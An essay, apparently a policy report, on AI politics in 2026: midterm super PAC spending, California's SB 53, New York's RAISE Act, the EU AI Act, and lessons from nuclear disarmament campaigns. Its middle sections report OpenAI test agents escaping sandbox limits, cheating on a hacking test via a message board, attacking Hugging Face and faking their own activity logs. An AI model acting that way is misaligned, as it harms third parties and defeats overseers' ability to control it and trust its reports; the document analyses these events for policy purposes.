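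Every politician whom Tomorrow Together or Guardrails Alliance opposed lost. Gage gives the record as 11 out of 11, which counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten politicians were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The wave does not explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat, but he is only one candidate.

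### Whether AI changed any votes

The Center for AI Safety favours regulation and had reason to claim the congressional results as a victory, but its newsletter cautioned that AI's effect on them was unclear. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but notes that more people said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

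Other polls found that almost nobody based their vote on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) includes two from just before the election. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported a third after the election in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

| What pollsters measured | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| AI or data centers the most important issue for their vote (New York Times/Siena) | Under 0.5% |
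| AI the most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% |
| AI drove their vote (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% |
| AI and data centers a crucial or major factor (exit poll) | 56% |

The 56 percent figure is much higher because voters could call several issues a major factor but could name only one as the most important. It is closer to a measure of concern than of salience. The low figures also understate AI's influence if, as Hashim and colleagues suggest, AI contributes to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Someone who voted against a senator because of high electricity bills would tell a pollster that she cared about the cost of living, even if she blamed a data center for those bills.

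Campaign professionals evidently thought AI could win votes. In almost half of the key House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in public notes telling friendly groups which messages to use. AI and technology ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertisements, ahead of crime. These professionals have better data than most outsiders, but they can be wrong. Attacking data centers was also a convenient way to criticize the president's friends.

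Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans on its early list of losers were "boosters" in the magazine's AI ratings of every member of Congress. This means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the defeated ones would be too, even if AI had no effect on how people voted.

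Local ballot measures give much clearer evidence because they dealt only with data centers. Voters sided against the industry in 40 out of 41. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control also had tough positions on data centers in their platforms.

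Loss of control played a much smaller part. One advertisement in Montana featured the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, and the candidate whom Leading the Future supported in that state lost. But the advertisement was unusual enough that Hashim and colleagues singled it out. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt that the world was slipping out of their control. That mood could translate into support for a law on testing AI models, a tax on data centers, or no particular policy.

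The elections may have affected politicians more than voters. Much of a super PAC's power comes from fear, since a legislator who expects millions of dollars in hostile ads may drop a bill before the PAC spends anything. Leading the Future now looks less frightening. It reported no new donations in the quarter before the election (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. But even if AI decided no races, a senator who wants compulsory testing has less to lose now than she did in August 2025.

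### What each route can do

Persuading officials directly costs much less than an election campaign. At an illustrative $150,000 a year each, the $15 million spent on Bores would pay for 100 advocates for a year, nearly twice as many as Green-Lowe found in all of American AI governance. Finding 100 good advocates quickly would be hard, and some super PAC donors would not pay for briefings. Still, the comparison supports Segerie's complaint that election campaigns rarely reach the 100 to 1,000 people who shape AI policy, since voters who see an advertisement about data centers will not explain loss of control to the staffers who draft bills.

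Officials can agree with everything in a briefing and still do nothing, because nobody will punish them for it. They can also lose their seats. When more than 40 House seats change hands in one election, advocates lose officials they have spent years briefing, and the new members may start below Level 0. Voters still worry about AI after an election, and a senator's defeat can frighten dozens of colleagues whom no advocate has met.

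Kuperman thinks that politicians won't care about AI until it is obvious that voters do, and he is promoting the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz for president. One reader replied that if, hypothetically, advocates had a 10 percent chance of persuading a likely president to accept a treaty and a 1 percent chance of electing an outsider, they should choose persuasion. Kuperman answered that the two are compatible and that the outsider's campaign would help by attracting coverage. The ideas are compatible, but the two efforts would compete to some extent for donors' money and advocates' time.

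The new Congress will need both kinds of pressure. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar promised before the election that his party would summon AI executives to hearings if it won the House, and it can now do so without anyone else's approval. Passing laws will be harder, even though Donald Trump will face an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax and can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

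Public First tried to elect sympathetic Republicans, and most of them lost. Advocates will therefore have to persuade Republicans who are already in office, few of whom were elected because of what they said about AI. Hawley, one such Republican, has reached Level 3, but Segerie could find only about three members of either party who had.

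## From political decisions to safety measures inside AI companies

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill written by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require more technical work from AI developers than any American law in force. Developers would have to put their most capable models through federal tests before release, including tests for loss of control, or pay at least $1 million a day. The senators introduced the bill in September 2025 and Congress has not passed it, so they will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

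The laws that passed are milder. They mostly require AI companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risks and to report the worst accidents. OpenAI and some of its competitors changed their practices in 2026, but a humiliating incident and pressure from officials seem to have influenced them more than any AI safety law did.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), these risks include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which is the closest the law comes to addressing alignment. Every three months,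 these developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explains that developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. In principle, a company with a weak test for loss of control can comply by describing that test accurately. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies subject to the law's main duties.

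New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was too broad and vague, so she had the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the act still goes further than California's in two ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new state office can write detailed rules. That office could respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature, which partly addresses the worry that early laws lock in bad rules. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

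The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Companies may sign its code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to assess and reduce risks that include loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

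| Law or bill | Main technical duty | Who checks | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reports | New state office; attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
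| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Pass through federal tests before release | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie fears that the regulator will never impose the AI Act's large maximum fine, in which case it would deter nobody. The regulator has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether he is right.

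In the United States, the Trump administration opposes even the milder laws. In December 2025, it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules. Three months later, the administration asked Congress for a light national law that would override the state laws. The Democrats who will control Congress from January are unlikely to agree without getting stricter rules in return.

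### What the bills lost on the way

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. That bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed it and that eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in a letter to the governor, Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed the bill and commissioned a report from experts.

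Wiener tried again in July 2025, when he added compulsory outside audits to SB 53, but the final version only requires companies to disclose whether they used an auditor. The audit requirement in New York's bill was also removed after fierce opposition. Illinois kept one in its own law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 and will be the first real test of compulsory audits in the United States. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while those resembling existing industry practice became law.

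Few voters probably followed any of this. Three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, officially sponsored SB 53, and its substance came largely from Newsom's experts. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the late cuts to lobbying by the technology industry. This is close to what Culpepper would predict for an issue with low salience.

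Late amendments also reduced the number of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). This matters because SB 53 gives the state no routine way to verify that companies follow their own frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

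Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so, but Nathan Calvin of Encode agrees that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor who visited once a year might easily have missed an attack that developed over about six weeks, though a good auditor might have noticed beforehand that OpenAI's teams were slow to act on alarms. The bill's shutdown requirement would have helped less, since OpenAI could not have switched off the agents before it realised what they were doing.

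### Incident reporting, from proposal to practice

Incident reporting has gone further toward becoming law than any other measure alignment researchers have asked for, so it is a good example to trace.

The idea came from Newsom's expert advisers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, built around the principle "trust but verify". The law firm Farella Braun + Martel summarised one of the report's suggestions as a public registry of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medicines. Anyone can read an air accident report, and airlines that were not involved learn from it.

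SB 53's reporting system is much more private. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public records law. The public gets only an annual summary without company names, the first due in January 2027. New York's reports will also be confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

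Confidentiality may lead companies to report more candidly, because a confidential report cannot embarrass them or show hackers how to repeat an attack. But it also means that reports to the state will rarely serve as warning shots.

The definition of an incident is a bigger problem. Companies must report harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and any loss of control that kills or injures even one person. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Companies must also report dangerous deception by a model, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

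Inside OpenAI, several people had seen parts of the problem. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give the sequence:

- Late May: an internal team noticed an agent posting on a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: after an automated alert, another team found more of the same activity.
- 5 July: the message board broke down, which set off a formal security incident.
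- 11 July: the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- About a week later: OpenAI worked out what had happened.

If a law had made unauthorised internet access reportable, somebody at OpenAI would have had to decide in May or June whether to report it to the state, and would have had to find out what the other teams knew. This internal inquiry is probably the main way a reporting law could make a company safer, even if nobody in government read the report. SB 53 did not create that duty, because the activity had hurt no one.

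Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her uncertainty counts against the law, because a legislator in her position should be able to find out whether companies are complying.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own in which models got into other organisations' systems, and none of those were reportable either. But voluntary disclosure has gaps. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an attack that the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website in May.

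### Pressure without a safety law

On 10 September, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had already conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Mission Local judged that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail". Hawley is conducting his investigation through a subcommittee he leads, but he will have to hand it over when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

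The published account relied partly on work by outsiders. OpenAI gave access to Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to cheat on their test and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings went far beyond what the public knew in July, and they make Klonick's diagnosis that someone had left the door open look less complete than it did then.

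But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The three researchers had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries, so they had to give much of the reading to Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's staff had noticed the activity in May. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95 percent of the agents, and they agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or its response were adequate. Cotra herself said that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators in.

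State prosecutors had more leverage. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI may dispute the state's count, but if the figures are roughly right, one investigation under ordinary consumer law uncovered more than 50 incidents that neither SB 53 nor voluntary disclosure had made public.

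Bonta brought his claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisances, both much older than modern AI. The fine could be trivial if a court counted each of 55 undisclosed incidents as one violation. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing, it would total about $275,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled, would make it far larger. Whatever the fine, the court order he wants matters more, since it could forbid OpenAI to run such tests without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

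Bonta also had some influence over OpenAI before the attack. In 2025 he approved its conversion into a more conventional business, on terms that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising Politico's reporting. The agreement mainly stopped OpenAI from abolishing the safety and security committee it had set up in 2024, and that committee did not prevent the attack.

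The federal government has obtained a more technical measure by agreement. After the alarm over Mythos in the spring, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. This is a real safety measure that required no statute, but it is voluntary. Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. The model that ran most of the agents at OpenAI, for example, was attacking other companies' computers while it was still unreleased.

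### What companies would have done anyway

After the attack, OpenAI briefly paused training and announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. Alignment researchers want these sorts of measures, and OpenAI announced them months before California sued. But political pressure alone probably doesn't explain them. After its models broke into another firm, OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to fix its test environment even without political pressure.

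It is similarly hard to tell whether SB 53 changed what companies do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks and assess severe risks. While legislators were debating the state bills, Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law, which it said was meant to inform the debate. If a law requires what companies have themselves proposed, their compliance is weak evidence that the law changed anything. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which SB 53 made a company change how it trains or tests a model.

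The law might still stop companies from backsliding. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, accepts compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. Companies face no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, but under a transparency law they can be fined for breaking their published frameworks.

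There are already signs that this protection is weak. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found in its safety index in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. By making promises enforceable, the law may encourage companies to promise less, although competition could explain the retreat equally well.

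Another risk is that the law's reporting becomes routine paperwork. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, otherwise approves of the law's restraint but notes that companies must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. Unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses these summaries, companies will soon learn to copy the last one. The office is used to wildfires and earthquakes, and would need to hire people who can judge companies' evidence about loss of control.

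A better defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to produce evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that it makes sense for legislators to begin by collecting information, because acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed. The report is not entirely detached, since one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, at OpenAI. They acknowledge that California must do more to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. By their own standard, the law's first year went badly, because the most informative AI accident to date produced no report.

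The law gave OpenAI something specific to ask California to change. A legislator who wants to cover accidents during tests can now amend a definition instead of designing a reporting system from scratch. Mission Local quotes Newsom's spokesperson as saying SB 53 was "designed to be updated". If California updates it in 2027, the weak first law will have been more useful than it seemed in July.

### Public money for alignment research

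Governments can also pay for alignment research directly, without forcing companies to do anything. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for researchers around the world. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, so not all of the money is public. The money can support dozens of academics who might never join an AI company, but it is a tiny fraction of what those companies spend on making models more capable.

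The United States has promised more than it has delivered. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI, including safeguards, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found little follow-up. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for investment in controlling models, making them robust and understanding their inner workings, all relevant to alignment, but CSIS found few concrete details of how the government would do this. New York has gone ahead on its own with a $55 million AI research center at Binghamton, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), though only some of that money is likely to go to safety.

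Public funding for alignment research needs less political will than regulation because it places no burden on companies. It therefore also doesn't require them to use the findings.

### Whether rules against other harms also serve alignment

Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about jobs and children to win measures that also reduce the larger risks. One way to test this is to ask which rules would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

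Child safety rules mostly concern products that children use. A law that made ChatGPT safer for teenagers, with age checks, tests of how it responds to talk of suicide and a duty to report harm, would not have applied to an unreleased model attacking servers from a research network. Nor would it cover much else that alignment researchers fear, since a company is likely to use its most capable models internally first. Limits on a data center's water use or noise are even less relevant, because they can be enforced without knowing what the models inside are doing.

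Lawsuits over harm to children could change how AI companies treat other risks. When Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, its attorney general accused them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings and putting children at great risk, according to Action News Jax. A company that has paid heavily for ignoring one kind of warning may take others more seriously. The suit could also make internal documents public. But it could equally lead the company to spend its safety budget on the harms that most upset juries, leaving less for preventing loss of control.

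The EU provides better support for Trippenbach's argument. Its code of practice covers manipulation of the public and loss of control in the same process, so a company that sets up a team to assess one has to assess the other. Segerie's think tank, which exists because of catastrophic risks, is helping the EU's AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation. A campaign about chatbots that manipulate teenagers could strengthen an office that also examines loss of control. This is possible only because the drafters included both dangers in the rules from the start.

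California's lawsuit is a more surprising example. Legislators wrote the Unfair Competition Law to protect people from dishonest businesses and weren't thinking about alignment, but it has so far been more useful against OpenAI than SB 53. It applies to anything a company says about its products, whether or not anyone foresaw the danger. If Bonta wins, a judge applying consumer law may set binding terms for how OpenAI contains the models it tests, which no AI safety law in California or New York does.

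## What the nuclear weapons campaigns achieved

Campaigns about AI are too recent for anyone to judge their long-term results. But people have campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1945, and many of the officials they tried to influence have since published memoirs or given interviews. The historian Lawrence Wittner used these sources and government archives to write a three-volume history of the disarmament movement. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he concluded that public opinion, driven by the movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. Other historians credit military strategy, or leaders who wanted disarmament anyway.

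| Period | What campaigners wanted | What they got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–46 | Civilian and international control of atomic energy | Civilian control in the United States | International control |
| 1954–63 | An end to nuclear tests | A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water | A ban on underground tests |
| 1980s | A freeze on nuclear arsenals; no new missiles in Europe | A treaty removing one class of missile | The freeze |
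| 2007–17 | A treaty banning nuclear weapons | The treaty | Any member that has nuclear weapons |

### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic bomb test, a group of scientists working on the project in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the US government a secret report. In the Franck Report (1945), they described themselves as aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before deciding whether to use it on Japan. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control.

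The scientists suggested enforcing such an agreement by having inspectors either ration uranium ore at the mines or keep exact accounts of every pound mined. Plan A would treat AI chips in much the same way. The scientists also predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

The Franck group could press its case only from the inside, because the public did not know the bomb existed. Better-placed insiders disagreed with the group. A panel of four physicists, including Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee in charge of bomb policy decided that the United States should use the bomb without warning. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that neither the panel nor the committee seriously considered the Franck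 group's recommendations on international control. Officials were so angry about the group's report that they inked out some sentences in every copy, according to notes published with *The Franck Report* (1945).

After Hiroshima, the scientists could speak in public. They formed associations, lobbied Congress and opposed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic research. The Atomic Energy Act, dated 1 August 1946 in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, put a civilian commission in charge instead. The scientists deserve some of the credit, but President Truman came to favour civilian control too, and Congress could establish it without any other country's agreement. Civilian control did little to restrain the arms race, since the commission went on to build thousands of bombs.

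International control of nuclear weapons was hard to achieve. Truman had called the bomb "the greatest thing in history", but Wittner (2013) argues in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* that public pressure soon led him to authorise the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed.

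Wittner says in *The Forgotten Element in Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2024) that the plan "owed much to the postwar agitation". That may be right, but the United States also gave up fairly little by making the offer, since it would have kept its monopoly until the last stage. American scientists could put pressure on Truman but had no comparable way to pressure Stalin.

### Fallout and the test ban

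On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. People could now object to nuclear weapons because of the harm tests were already causing, as well as the possibility of nuclear war.

Scientists helped to show the harm from nuclear tests. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. A Senate subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and demanded the names of people who had helped to collect signatures, but he refused to give them. Also starting in 1958, volunteers and researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth, eventually about 300,000, for the Baby Tooth Survey. They measured strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that gets into milk and then into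 growing bones and teeth. Children born after large tests had more of it.

The private remarks Wittner found are strong evidence that officials felt the pressure, since they had no reason to flatter protesters in a closed meeting. In 1957, when weapons scientists urged President Eisenhower to continue testing, he replied that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, President Kennedy waited nearly eight months before resuming atmospheric tests, partly because his secretary of state expected a serious political reaction.

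When Kennedy then sought a treaty, Norman Cousins, the co-chair of the campaign group SANE, carried messages between him and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Cousins also helped to write the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks in June 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that summer. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling most of the credit for pushing Kennedy toward it.

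But Kennedy approached Cousins in November 1962, a month after the Cuban missile crisis. Coming close to nuclear war gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a good reason to want an agreement regardless of the protests, and Wittner's account passes over this. Officials also worried about "world opinion", which is broader than a protest movement. People in Japan would have been furious about the poisoned fishermen even without a petition. *Confronting the Bomb* quotes a reply by the historian David Patterson, who accepts that the movement mattered but considers it only one of several important influences.

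The treaty did not cover underground tests. Both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than they had before, and the United States kept testing until 1992, when Congress forced a halt. The movement shrank after the treaty. Wittner says that many activists were exhausted or turned their attention to the Vietnam War, and that many, like the general public, believed the treaty had helped to end the nuclear crisis.

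The episode is the best precedent for leading with everyday harms, since, as Trippenbach and colleagues could point out, worry about children's teeth helped to produce the first nuclear arms control treaty. It is also the best warning against that approach. The treaty removed the fallout that most parents had objected to, but left governments free to go on designing new weapons.

### The Freeze and the missiles in Europe

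Around 1980, American peace groups united behind the defence analyst Randall Forsberg's proposal for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners in Western Europe had a more immediate aim, which was to stop the American cruise and Pershing missiles due to arrive in late 1983.

Both movements were far larger than the protests against AI. Wittner counts nearly a million marchers in New York in June 1982, about a thousand times as many as at the largest march against AI. That autumn, the Freeze won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and its support in polls was 70 to 80 percent. An estimated five million people demonstrated around the world in the autumn of 1983.

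The Reagan administration took the Freeze seriously enough to organise against it. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, on a group he ran from spring 1982. McFarlane told officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and elsewhere to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days.

The United States never adopted the freeze, and the new missiles arrived in Europe on schedule. In 1984, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Many voters must therefore have supported both the freeze and Reagan, its leading opponent, as one would expect if they cared more about other issues. Overpeck (2012) reports in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* that as many as eight in ten people supported a freeze in 1982, but about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour one. Americans who want AI to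 slow down but worry about China are in a similar position.

Protest did influence policy in less direct ways. Congress, where Democrats had begun to court disarmament groups, funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Reagan wanted and demanded a serious effort at arms control in return. Reagan also changed his rhetoric, saying from April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

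The most important result came from the "zero option", which Reagan proposed in November 1981. The United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union removed all of its intermediate-range missiles, which were already in place. Some officials never expected the Soviet Union to accept. Thomas Graham, an American arms control official, said the purpose was to make the talks fail so that the deployment could go ahead. Others denied this, but all those Wittner cites connected the offer to antinuclear feeling in Europe. On the night of the announcement, one official joked to a campaigner that the administration had got the idea from her movement's banners. The New York march cannot have caused the offer, since it took place seven months later.

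In 1987, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted the American offer and agreed to remove the missiles, dropping his earlier demand for limits on Reagan's planned missile defence system. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, thought it would be "political dynamite" for the United States to back out after defending the offer for so long. Margaret Thatcher, who had supported the offer in the hope that the Soviets would refuse it, also had to accept the result. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December.

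This history suggests that conditional promises, like the one Stop the AI Race wants from AI companies, may be useful even when they are insincere. An executive could make one believing that the other companies never will, but the promise may still be worth having if a rival might one day accept it and breaking it would then be embarrassing.

### Who deserves the credit for the INF Treaty

Historians such as Hal Brands, William Inboden and John Lewis Gaddis credit Reagan's strategy of building up American strength and then negotiating. A Hoover Institution book also credits him with persuading the Soviets to reduce their arsenals, through a strategy that did not change after his first year. George H. W. Bush said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd."

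Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, doubts that the buildup was decisive. Gorbachev later said the missile defence plan had not frightened him because his experts thought it would not work. Leffler gives Gorbachev most of the credit for ending the Cold War, and then Reagan, whose sincere wish to abolish nuclear weapons helped Gorbachev trust him. He admits that many Soviet officials said the opposite about missile defence. Gorbachev also had an obvious motive to deny that American spending had forced his hand.

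If Reagan already hated nuclear weapons, protesters may have had little to do with his change of policy. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces his views to 1945, when he planned to read a poem at an antinuclear rally in Hollywood but his film studio stopped him. That rally was part of the first wave of protest, though, so the example does not show that he formed his views without a movement's influence.

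Wittner reports that Gorbachev also often met the movement's leaders, and that scientists advised him to negotiate over the European missiles separately from missile defence. When Gorbachev proposed this to his colleagues in February 1987, he called it a response to world public opinion. The scientists' influence was closer to inside advice than to public campaigning, although the mass protests probably gave their advice more weight.

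Wittner's and Leffler's accounts are more compatible than they seem. Protest helps to explain why the West made the offer and could not withdraw it, while Gorbachev's leadership explains why the Soviet Union accepted it. A history published by Macmillan finds that the Freeze movement's consensus-minded style limited its power, but that the movement still changed the debate and made policymakers less confrontational. These effects would not have produced a treaty if Gorbachev had remained a minor figure, and the campaigners could not have brought him to power.

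### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to around 100 million people. Freeze groups held viewing parties and trained members to give interviews. Conservatives feared mass hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone, but the hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

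Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) found that the film had not changed views on armaments or nuclear war, or started a new movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, possibly part of the same research, in which support for the Freeze did not change.

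Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people two weeks before the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them, and they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, but they felt less able to make a difference. Many of these changes appeared in people who had not watched the film, so the publicity around it probably mattered. Concurrent news of the missiles' arrival in Europe may also have contributed.

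These findings are compatible, because people can think about a danger more often without changing their minds about what to do. The surveys show that the film affected salience and intentions, but they do not show an effect on support for policies or on what people did in the following months. Trippenbach and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say that it changed public opinion and policy.

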